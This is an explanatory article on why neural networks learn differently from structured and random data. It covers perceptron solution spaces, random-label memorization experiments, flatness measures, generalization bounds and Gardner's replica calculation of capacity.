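# Why neural networks learn differently from structured data and random data

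## What are random data, structured data and the solution space of a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as "cat" or "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels of a set of examples. A large enough network can also match labels assigned by coin flips. Comparing the two cases can show what the regularities in real data contribute to learning.

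Neural networks usually consist of simple units arranged in layers, as *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) explains for physicists. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here $w$ denotes all the weights together, and $f(w,x)$ denotes the network's output on input $x$.

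Training needs a loss function, a single number that grows with the mismatch between outputs and labels. With $P$ training examples, whose inputs are $x^\mu$ and labels $y^\mu$ ($\mu$ numbers the examples), the squared loss is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(y^\mu-f(w,x^\mu)\big)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights downhill: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Large networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, a variant that needs less computation because it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

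The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the same fraction on new examples from the same source. A network with low training error and high test error has memorized, meaning that it has fitted individual examples in a way that doesn't help with new ones. The loss can keep falling long after the training error reaches zero. For example, many classifiers with labels $+1$ and $-1$ use the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f})$ for each example, which decreases as the output $f$ moves further in the direction of the correct label $y$ but never reaches zero.

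### The solution space

Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, define the aim of training as finding weights $w$ such that $f(w,x^\mu)=y^\mu$ for every example in the training set. Any such $w$ is a solution, and the solution space is the set of all solutions.

This set is easiest to see in the simplest network, a perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. With two weights, it computes the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the weights and each input can be drawn as arrows in the plane. To fit an example, the weight arrow must be less than 90 degrees from the input arrow if the label is $+1$, and more than 90 degrees from it if the label is $-1$. Only the direction of the weight arrow matters, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign.

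Suppose three inputs point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, all with the label $+1$. The first example rules out half the plane and leaves the directions from $-90$ to $90$ degrees. The second also rules out half the plane, but the first has already ruled out part of that half, so the directions from $-30$ to $90$ degrees remain. The third leaves a wedge from $30$ to $90$ degrees, and every weight arrow inside it is a solution.

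The same picture still holds with more weights. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) fixes the length of the weight vector, so the candidates form a sphere, and each example rules out half of it. The remaining region is connected and has no holes. That can change if the weights take a different form. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2025) contrasts the sphere with the binary perceptron, whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Its candidates are the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and a walk along the edges from one solution to another may have to pass through corners that are not solutions.

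Three inputs define three lines through the origin of the weight plane, and these lines cut the plane into six wedges, one for each labeling that the perceptron can produce. Three inputs have eight possible labelings, so two have no solution. Here, those two give the middle input a different label from both outer ones. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, recall Thomas Cover's theorem that this count does not depend on where the inputs lie, as long as they avoid special alignments (here, two inputs on one line through the origin).

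The sizes of the wedges depend on the angles between the inputs. With inputs at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, all six wedges are 60 degrees wide. With inputs at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, there are still six wedges, but two are 160 degrees wide and the other four are only 10. Each wide wedge contains the solutions for a labeling that gives all three similar inputs the same label, and each narrow wedge contains the solutions for a labeling that splits them.

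### Two meanings of "structure"

"Structured data" can therefore refer to two things, which researchers do not always distinguish. One is structure in the inputs alone, independent of any labels. Mézard describes three forms of it.

The first is a low effective dimension. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look like noise, and the ones that look like digits occupy a region of much lower dimension. Researchers estimate this dimension from the distances between neighboring images. If $P$ points fill a region of dimension $D$, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbor shrinks like $P^{-1/D}$. Doubling the number of points halves this distance on a line but reduces it by less than 5 percent in 15 dimensions. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard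 and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each.

Correlation is another form. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, and the covariance matrix records such tendencies for every pair of input components $i$ and $j$:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}x_i^\mu x_j^\mu ,$$

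where each component has an average of zero. If the components are independent, the entries off the diagonal differ from zero only by the accident of a finite sample. The eigenvectors of $C$ are directions in the space of inputs, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. Real data typically have a few directions with very large variance and a long tail of small ones. Mézard's remaining form is composition: a photograph of a lecture hall contains students, who have heads, which have eyes. A covariance matrix captures little of this.

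The other meaning of structure concerns the labels. Labels may depend on the inputs, as when a person labels a photograph "cat", or they may be unrelated to them. The dependence can take many forms. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, point out that two data sets may have the same size, class balance, and input mean and covariance, while one has its labels in large separate blocks and the other has them finely interwoven. Rotondo and colleagues define structure entirely in terms of the labels. They count data as structured when only some labelings are admissible, for instance when two similar images of a zero must receive the same label.

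Inputs with or without structure, and labels with or without dependence on the inputs, make four combinations.

| | Labels depend on the inputs | Labels drawn by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured inputs** | Photographs with their true labels | Photographs with coin-flip labels |
| **Random inputs** | Lists of independent Gaussian numbers, labeled by a fixed rule | Lists of independent Gaussian numbers with coin-flip labels |

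Random labels are drawn once, before training, and then stay fixed, so a network can in principle memorize them. But it cannot do better than guessing on new examples, because there is no rule to learn. Test error is therefore useful only in the left-hand column of the table.

In the bottom row, physicists call the case with coin-flip labels the storage problem, because the network can only store the answers. They call the case with labels from a rule the teacher–student setting, in which a "teacher" network with fixed weights produces the labels and a "student" network has to learn them from the examples. A solution always exists if the student has the same form as the teacher, because the teacher's own weights are one. Most exact theory covers this row. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) still describes inputs without structure, either Gaussian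 or strings of random bits, as the assumption behind most analyses of what networks can learn.

Practical machine learning belongs in the top left cell. Comparing it with the bottom right cell changes both the inputs and the labels, so any difference could come from either. The aim is to find out which of the two kinds of structure changes the solution space, and whether it adds or removes solutions, rearranges them, or alters how steeply the loss rises around them. This requires ways to measure the solution space, which can't be drawn for a network with more than three weights.

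### Measuring the solution space

The first measure says how hard the examples press on the weights. The load is

$$\alpha=\frac{P}{N},$$

the number of examples divided by the number of adjustable weights $N$. For a perceptron, which has one weight per input component, $N$ is also the dimension of the input. The three examples and two weights above have a load of 1.5. Bae and Jeong train networks with 2,461 weights on 512 images, a load of about 0.21. As $\alpha$ grows the solution space shrinks, and the capacity is the largest load at which solutions still typically exist. Most theorems about capacity concern the limit in which $P$ and $N$ both grow without bound at a fixed ratio, where the passage from "almost always a solution" to "almost never" becomes abrupt. The load is blind to the content of the data: photographs with true labels and the same photographs with coin-flip labels have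 the same $\alpha$.

Measuring how many solutions exist calls for logarithms, because the volume of the solution space changes exponentially with the number of weights. The usual quantity is the logarithm of the volume divided by $N$, or of the number of solutions if the weights are binary. A typical solution is one drawn uniformly from the whole set. Training has no obligation to find a typical one, so it matters what surrounds the particular solution that training does find. Local entropy measures this. For a reference solution $\tilde w$ it is

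$$S(d)=\frac{1}{N}\ln \mathcal{N}(\tilde w,d),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\tilde w,d)$ is the number, or the volume, of solutions at distance $d$ from $\tilde w$. In the binary perceptron, $d$ is the fraction of weights that differ. Malatesta notes that local entropy then has a ceiling, $-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d)$, which it reaches when there are no examples to satisfy. With 1,000 weights and $d=0.1$ the ceiling is about 0.33, which corresponds to roughly $10^{140}$ settings of the weights. A local entropy of 0.2 at that distance would mean that only a minute fraction of those settings are solutions, and still leave about $10^{87}$ of them.

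This count excludes any setting that makes even one mistake. For trained networks, Bae and Jeong instead include every setting at distance $d$, weighted by a factor that falls exponentially as its loss rises.

A more common approach looks at the shape of the loss at the solution itself. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j},$$

and at a minimum, where the slopes are zero, a small step $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Large eigenvalues of $H$ mark directions in which the loss climbs quickly. A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises fast. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turn this into a number by taking the worst rise within a radius $\varepsilon$:

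$$\text{sharpness}\;\propto\;\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[L(w+\delta)-L(w)\big]}{1+L(w)} .$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian determines the result. Others use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. The Hessian describes only the immediate surroundings of one point, whereas local entropy can measure how many good settings lie within any chosen distance.

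Sharpness is a flawed measure for any comparison between solutions because it depends on how the weights encode the function. Dinh and colleagues show that in a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number $a$ and dividing those of the next layer by $a$ leaves every output unchanged. Consider one ReLU unit, $f=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, and a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. Any positive pair with $w_1w_2=1$ fits the example exactly, and all such pairs compute the same function. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the squared loss is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is 4 at $(1,\,1)$ and about 200 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so sharpness differs fiftyfold between two encodings of the same function.

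The other eigenvalue in this example is zero, which is just as misleading, because it belongs to the direction that leads from one equivalent pair to the next. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls this "false flatness" and reserves "intrinsic flatness" for directions in which the function changes but the loss on the training examples hardly does. Volume is a misleading measure of flatness too. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

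This problem does not arise for the perceptron, because theorists fix the length of its weight vector or allow only the values $+1$ and $-1$. For deeper networks, some measures do not change when one layer's weights are scaled up and another's are scaled down in this way. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) use two of them, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They also argue that even a sound measure of sharpness partly reflects the function the network computes. A boundary between two close classes requires precise weights, so a network may reach a sharp solution because its task is intricate, without having memorized anything.

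## What happens when a network is trained on random labels or random images?

A simple way to separate the two kinds of structure is to destroy one and keep the other. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the ten classes and left the images, networks and training settings unchanged.

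| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two connect each unit to every unit in the layer below. All four also fit the true labels perfectly. With 50,000 training images, the load is only 0.03 to 0.04, so the networks had ample spare capacity. The result extended to a much larger data set, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on it with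 random labels, and Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the purpose.

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The loss was slower to start falling, but once it did, the network converged quickly. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached the 90 percent expected from guessing.

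Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images whose pixels had been shuffled separately for each image, and on images replaced with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted these too, and began to converge sooner than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are easier to label differently because they lie further apart than photographs of the same class. Nearby inputs with different labels also cause the narrow wedges in the perceptron example.

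### What the random-label test ruled out

Classical theory explains low test error by limits on what a model can fit. One measure of those limits is Rademacher complexity. For a set $\mathcal H$ of functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and coin-flip labels $\sigma_i=\pm1$, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

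the best match to random labels that any function in the set achieves, averaged over the coin flips. A value near 0 guarantees that training error and test error are close. For networks that fit random labels the value is about 1, its maximum, and the guarantee is empty. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of points on which the set can produce every labeling, fails for the same reason. Uniform stability, a bound on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes, fails for another: it takes no account of the labels. It therefore has the same value for the small Inception network with true labels, where the test error is 14 percent, and with random labels, where it is 90 percent.

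Explicit regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, did not explain the difference either. The small Inception network lost about three points of test accuracy when trained without any regularization. It still fitted the random labels when trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, although AlexNet no longer did.

What remains possible is a measure that depends on the solution itself. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such measures had existed for decades. His simplest example is a bound that assigns each function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing any data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate $R(h)$ and the training error rate $\hat R(h)$ satisfy

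$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

A natural choice is $P(h)=2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $h$. Applying a function that fits the random labels to the images reproduces the labels, so the program can't be much shorter than the labels themselves, which take $50{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx166{,}000$ bits for CIFAR-10. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. With true labels the program can be much shorter, and Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 percent on the test error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights. He also notes that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, fits partly random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well, so the behavior is not unique to neural networks.

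The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, but it is useful only if training arrives at a function that the prior happens to favor, which leaves a large part of the question open. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a related objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalization, whereas in newer accounts one particular model counts as simple because it has, for example, small weights or a short description. In their view, no theorem connects this second kind of simplicity to good generalization, and calling a model simple involves an unstated assumption about the world. Whether or not they are right, photographs with true labels have solutions with short descriptions, unlike photographs with random labels.

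### Which examples a network fits first

A network that can memorize random data might also memorize real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one pass through the data (an epoch) from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With Gaussian noise as inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. Real images with random labels did not match the chance pattern, which suggests that the network was using regularities in the images even though these could not help it predict the labels.

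They then replaced between 20 and 80 percent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on new, correctly labeled images peaked before the network had fitted much of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of images for which some tiny change would alter the network's classification. That share rose sharply during the later phase, so the boundaries between classes were becoming more intricate. The network probably learns real patterns first because images sharing a pattern push the weights in a common direction, while mislabeled images push them in unrelated ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

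Some of what a network learns in the early phase remains even after it has fitted every label. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained networks on partly randomized labels, then built simple classifiers from the activity of their inner layers using only the same corrupted labels. In most cases, the classifiers' accuracy on new images rose along with the network's, then fell less when the network's dropped. The inner layers had kept information about the true classes that the network's outputs no longer used.

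What a network learns from random data depends on how the data is randomized. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST after changing every label to a randomly chosen wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing, because the network can learn that an image of a 3 never carries the label 3. Its predictions still contained information about the true digit. Labels chosen this way look random but depend on the inputs, so the network can still learn from them.

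### What the first layers learn from random labels

A network can learn about the images even when the labels are independent of them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved this for the first layer. They assume Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$, random labels, and initial weights with no preferred direction. After training by stochastic gradient descent, the weight vector $w$ of a randomly chosen first-layer unit averages to zero over training runs, and its covariance $\Sigma_w=\mathbb E[ww^\top]$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma_x$ if the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$ are all different.

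The proof uses symmetry. Suppose we flip the sign of the inputs and the initial weights along one eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$. The distributions of the Gaussian inputs and the initial weights stay the same, and the labels are unaffected because they don't depend on the inputs. Gradient descent on the flipped data, starting from the flipped weights, produces the original trained weights with the same flip. The distribution of the trained weights must therefore also be unchanged by the flip. But the flip reverses the sign of the correlation between the weight along this eigenvector and the weight along any other, so that correlation must be zero. If the labels depended on the inputs, flipping the inputs would change the task and the argument would fail.

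The theorem does not determine how large the weights become along each eigenvector. In experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, Maennel and colleagues found that their size usually rises with the variance of the data along the eigenvector, then falls for the directions of greatest variance. They have not derived this pattern mathematically. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the filters of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 still lined up closely with the eigenvectors of small image patches. This also happened with true labels, perhaps because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the class of the photograph.

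This can make a network trained on random labels a better starting point for a new task. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with five random classes, then continued training it on 25,000 other images. It fitted the new images faster than a fresh network did, whether their labels were real or random. Larger weights alone could speed up training, so the researchers rescaled each layer to its original size before the second stage. In a simpler network, they then replaced the trained first-layer filters with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. This recovered nearly all of the gain, so the benefit came from the covariance of the filters and not from memory of particular images.

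In a second experiment with 50 random classes, the same kind of pretraining made the network learn more slowly than one without pretraining. Many ReLU units in the later layers had become so specialized that they returned zero for most of the new images. Wider layers reduced the problem. The two experiments also differed slightly in the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the length of pretraining, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. Across a large set of runs, pretraining on random labels sped up later training much more often than it slowed it. However, it did not reliably improve final accuracy. In both VGG16 experiments, test accuracy on real labels ended lower than without pretraining.

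*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks with an extra output layer trained to predict a random label for each training image from the network's internal features. This layer could predict almost none of the labels from first-layer features, but many from the features of later layers. Information that identifies individual images seems to build up with depth, which fits the division between early and later layers.

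### Do networks that memorize the same labels agree on new images?

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked whether there is one way to memorize a data set or many. They trained 20 convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under each of three conditions: true labels, random labels, and random pixels, where independent noise replaces the images. The networks had three convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 512 channels and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Networks in the same condition differed only in their initial weights.

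For each image, a network gives a probability distribution $p_m$ over the ten classes. With $M=20$ networks and their average prediction $\bar p$, Attri and Guth measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If every network is sure that an image shows a cat, both terms are zero. If half are sure of "cat" and half of "dog", each is certain but their average is not, and the divergence is $\log 2$. Networks that are all unsure in the same way do not count as disagreeing.

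With true labels, the networks disagreed little on either training images or unseen ones. With random labels, they diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training continued. With random pixels, they disagreed even more on unseen inputs, close to the level expected if 20 networks each picked a class at random. Networks trained on photographs with random labels stayed somewhat below that level, so the structure of the photographs may still have made their guesses slightly similar.

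The 20 networks trained on random labels did not agree on every new image, so the solution space for random labels contains many functions that match on the training images and differ elsewhere. The initial weights determine which of these functions training reaches. Random labels do not make such disagreement inevitable, since the networks would have agreed everywhere if they had all used the same measure of similarity to give each new image the label of the most similar training image.

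It would be a mistake to conclude that true labels remove these alternatives. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ components. Their network computes

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

The vector $a$ places all the inputs at different points along a line, and the thresholds $b_j$ fall just before each point in turn. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so $w_1$ can be set to fit its label. The second unit becomes active at the second point, where $w_2$ corrects the remaining error, and so on. For all 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, about 123,000 weights are enough to fit the true labels of the training images and any labels on the 10,000 test images. A convolutional network with millions of weights very probably has such bad solutions too. However, training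 from 20 starting points led to functions that nearly agreed when the labels were true, but not when they were random. The experiment covers only the solutions that training reaches, and doesn't count the others or measure the volume of weight space around each solution.

### How many times must a network see each example?

Attri and Guth also varied the training set from 3,125 to 50,000 images and the network's width from 1/16 to 8 times a base width. They trained each network for at most 100 epochs and recorded whether it fitted every example. The width needed to do so grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $n$. With a constant batch size, the exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. So with 16 times as many examples, the network had to be about three times as wide for random labels and four to seven times as wide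 for random pixels.

Most of the weights connect one wide layer to another, so their number grows roughly with the square of the width. A constant load would therefore give an exponent of 0.5. The exponent is a little below 0.5 for random labels on photographs and at or above 0.5 for random pixels. These figures are not strictly capacities, because a network that fails within 100 epochs might have found a solution with more training.

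The more surprising measurement concerns time. Each epoch shows the network every example once, so the number of epochs is also the number of presentations per example. For the networks at four times the base width, the number needed to reach 95 percent training accuracy followed

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac bn .$$

With a constant batch size, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, but the limit $a$, which the curve approaches for very large training sets, differed. Setting $b$ to 75,000 gives the following numbers of presentations.

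| Training data | Limit $a$ | With 3,125 examples | With 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The drop in $t_{95}$ is expected for true labels, since each new photograph of a cat helps with the others, but it is surprising for random labels. A simple lookup table stores each image and its label in a separate entry, so storing one takes the same work however many others there are, and $t_{95}$ would be constant. Since it falls, the examples must affect one another through the weights they share. Similarity between the images cannot be the whole reason, because the same drop occurs with random pixels.

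However, the formula allows a fairly mundane explanation. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the total number of presentations in the run, $an+b$. The fixed part, $b$, is about 75,000 presentations, or 700 updates with batches of 108 images, and each example adds a constant number more. Perhaps every network needs some updates to move its initial weights into a useful range, and a larger training set spreads these updates over more examples. The idea that the network stores each example independently would still be wrong, but a table that it fills in after a shared warm-up would fit the curve.

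In a second set of runs, Attri and Guth increased the batch size in proportion to $n$ to keep the number of updates per epoch constant. Networks still needed fewer presentations to memorize random labels in larger training sets. These runs do not settle whether a shorter warm-up explains this, because they also raised the learning rate in proportion to $n$. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per epoch therefore grew from 0.29 to 4.6, exactly as before, which would shorten a warm-up in the same way. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared in these runs, and the networks did not finish memorizing 12,500 or more examples within 100 epochs.

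Arpit and colleagues had earlier found the opposite trend, that a network of fixed size needs more epochs to fit noise as the training set grows. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this in small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. They estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. The time to memorize random labels depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of this capacity that the labels took up. It was roughly $12.07\,e^{11.1f}$ epochs, or about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and over 3,000 at half.

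Both findings can hold if they describe different ranges of $f$. At 0.785 bits per weight, the 166,000 bits in CIFAR-10's random labels would fill less than a tenth of the network that Attri and Guth timed. In that range the examples hardly compete for space, and a start-up period shared by all the examples could account for most of the training time. As a network fills up, competition for space would become the main factor. This is a guess, because the storage rate comes from a different type of network and nobody has followed a single network through both ranges.

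Attri and Guth present the formula for their curve as a description of five training-set sizes, not as a law. They ran each combination of width, size and condition once, and some of the random-pixel runs were unstable. All the networks belong to one convolutional family, and all the images are 32 pixels square. Attri and Guth did not identify why unrelated examples help one another, but they suggest measuring whether the gradients of such examples point in similar directions.

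## What does the solution space look like when the data are random?

For a perceptron with random inputs and coin-flip labels, mathematicians and physicists can describe the whole solution space, including the solutions that training never reaches.

### How many labelings can a perceptron produce?

Cover's theorem gives the number of labelings that a perceptron with $N$ weights can produce on $P$ inputs, as long as the inputs avoid special alignments:

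$$C(P,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The formula comes from adding the inputs one at a time. Each input adds a flat boundary through the origin of weight space, and the regions between the boundaries correspond to the labelings, as the wedges did. A new boundary cuts some regions in two, and each cut adds one labeling. The number of cuts equals the number of regions that the old boundaries mark out on the new one, which has $N-1$ dimensions, so

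$$C(P+1,N)=C(P,N)+C(P,N-1).$$

With two weights, the boundaries are lines. The origin splits each new line into two halves, and each half cuts one wedge in two, so every new input adds two labelings. Three inputs gave six wedges in the earlier example, and a fourth gives eight. The formula gives the same count, $2\,(1+3)=8$. Four inputs have 16 possible labelings, so the perceptron can produce half of them.

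The perceptron can produce half of all labelings when $P=2N$. Dividing $C(P,N)$ by the total number of labelings, $2^P$, gives the probability that $P-1$ fair coin flips produce at most $N-1$ heads. With $2N-1$ flips, this is as likely as getting at least $N$ heads. The share changes quickly on either side of $P=2N$. With 1,000 weights, the perceptron can produce all but about one in a million labelings of 1,800 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 labelings of 2,200 inputs. As $N$ grows, the change approaches a sudden drop from one to zero at a load of 2, which is the capacity.

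### Gardner's volume

Cover's count gives the chance that a random labeling has a solution, but not how much of the weight space the solutions occupy. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner proposed computing this volume and finding the load at which it vanishes. As Malatesta presents the calculation, it starts from the stability of each example,

$$\Delta^\mu=\frac{y^\mu}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i x_i^\mu ,$$

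where the weight vector has length $\sqrt N$ and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The perceptron classifies an example correctly if its stability is positive. One can also require every stability to reach a margin $\kappa$, so that small disturbances of the inputs do not change the outputs. The volume of solutions is then

$$Z=\int dw\,\prod_{\mu=1}^P\Theta(\Delta^\mu-\kappa),$$

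where the integral runs over the sphere of weight vectors and $\Theta$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The labels drop out of the problem. A Gaussian input and its negative are equally likely, so multiplying each input by its random label changes nothing, and all labels can be $+1$.

The average of $Z$ over random data is easy to compute but misleading. Every weight vector produces some labeling, so for a margin of zero the shares of the sphere that belong to the $2^P$ labelings add up to 1, and the average share is $2^{-P}$. This is true even at a load of 10, where almost no labeling has a solution. A few lucky labelings make up the whole average. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm,

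$$\phi=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\langle\ln Z\rangle ,$$

which gives the volume for typical data, $Z\approx e^{N\phi}$.

Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, so physicists use the replica method, which replaces the logarithm with powers of $Z$:

$$\ln Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{Z^n-1}{n}.$$

They first treat $n$ as a whole number, so that $Z^n$ is the volume of all groups of $n$ weight vectors, or replicas, that fit the same examples. The $n$ stabilities of each example are correlated Gaussian numbers, and the correlation between two of them is the overlap of the two weight vectors, $q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i w_i^a w_i^b$. Averaging over the data leaves an expression that depends only on these overlaps, and for large $N$ a single set of overlaps dominates it. The simplest guess, called replica symmetry, is that all pairs have the same overlap $q$. This gives a formula in which $n$ can be treated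 as a real number, and the last step is to let $n$ go to zero. That step contradicts the assumption that $n$ is whole and has no general justification, so mathematicians must confirm the results in other ways.

The number $q$ turns out to be the overlap between two typical solutions. It determines how quickly new examples shrink the solution space:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\alpha}=\int\frac{dx}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}\,\ln H\!\left(\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,x}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

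where $H(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $u$. Here $H$ is the fraction of the current solutions that also fit one new example, and $x$ stands for the luck of the draw. Before any examples arrive, $q=0$, so with a margin of zero $H=\tfrac12$ and the first examples each halve the volume. As examples accumulate, the solutions become more alike. They then tend to agree on a new example, so either nearly all of them survive it or nearly none do. The solution space shrinks to a point as $q$ approaches 1, which happens at the load

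$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}\,(x+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

For $\kappa=0$ the integral is $\tfrac12$ and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's result. Requiring a margin of 1 reduces the capacity to about 0.52. Mathematicians have since proved the formula for all $\kappa \ge 0$, where the solution space is convex.

### Weights of plus or minus one

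If each weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, there are $2^N$ candidates and $Z$ counts solutions instead of measuring a volume. Each candidate fits $P$ random examples with probability $2^{-P}$, so the average number of solutions is $2^{N-P}$, which falls below one at a load of 1. The capacity cannot be higher than that. But it can be lower, because rare data sets with very many solutions again inflate the average. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces this to the average of all the solutions, which points in a different random direction for each data set. Rare data sets in which this average is unusual dominate the count. ("Ising perceptron" is another name for the binary perceptron.)

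In the replica calculation, $\phi$ falls from $\ln 2$ at zero load to 0 at a load of about 0.833 and then becomes negative. But $\phi$ cannot be negative if any solution exists, since even a single solution gives $\phi=0$. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard therefore predicted in 1989 that the capacity is the load at which $\phi$ reaches zero. The replica-symmetric equations themselves do not break down at that load. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) proves that, when the margin is zero, they have exactly one solution at every load up to $4/\pi\approx1.27$.

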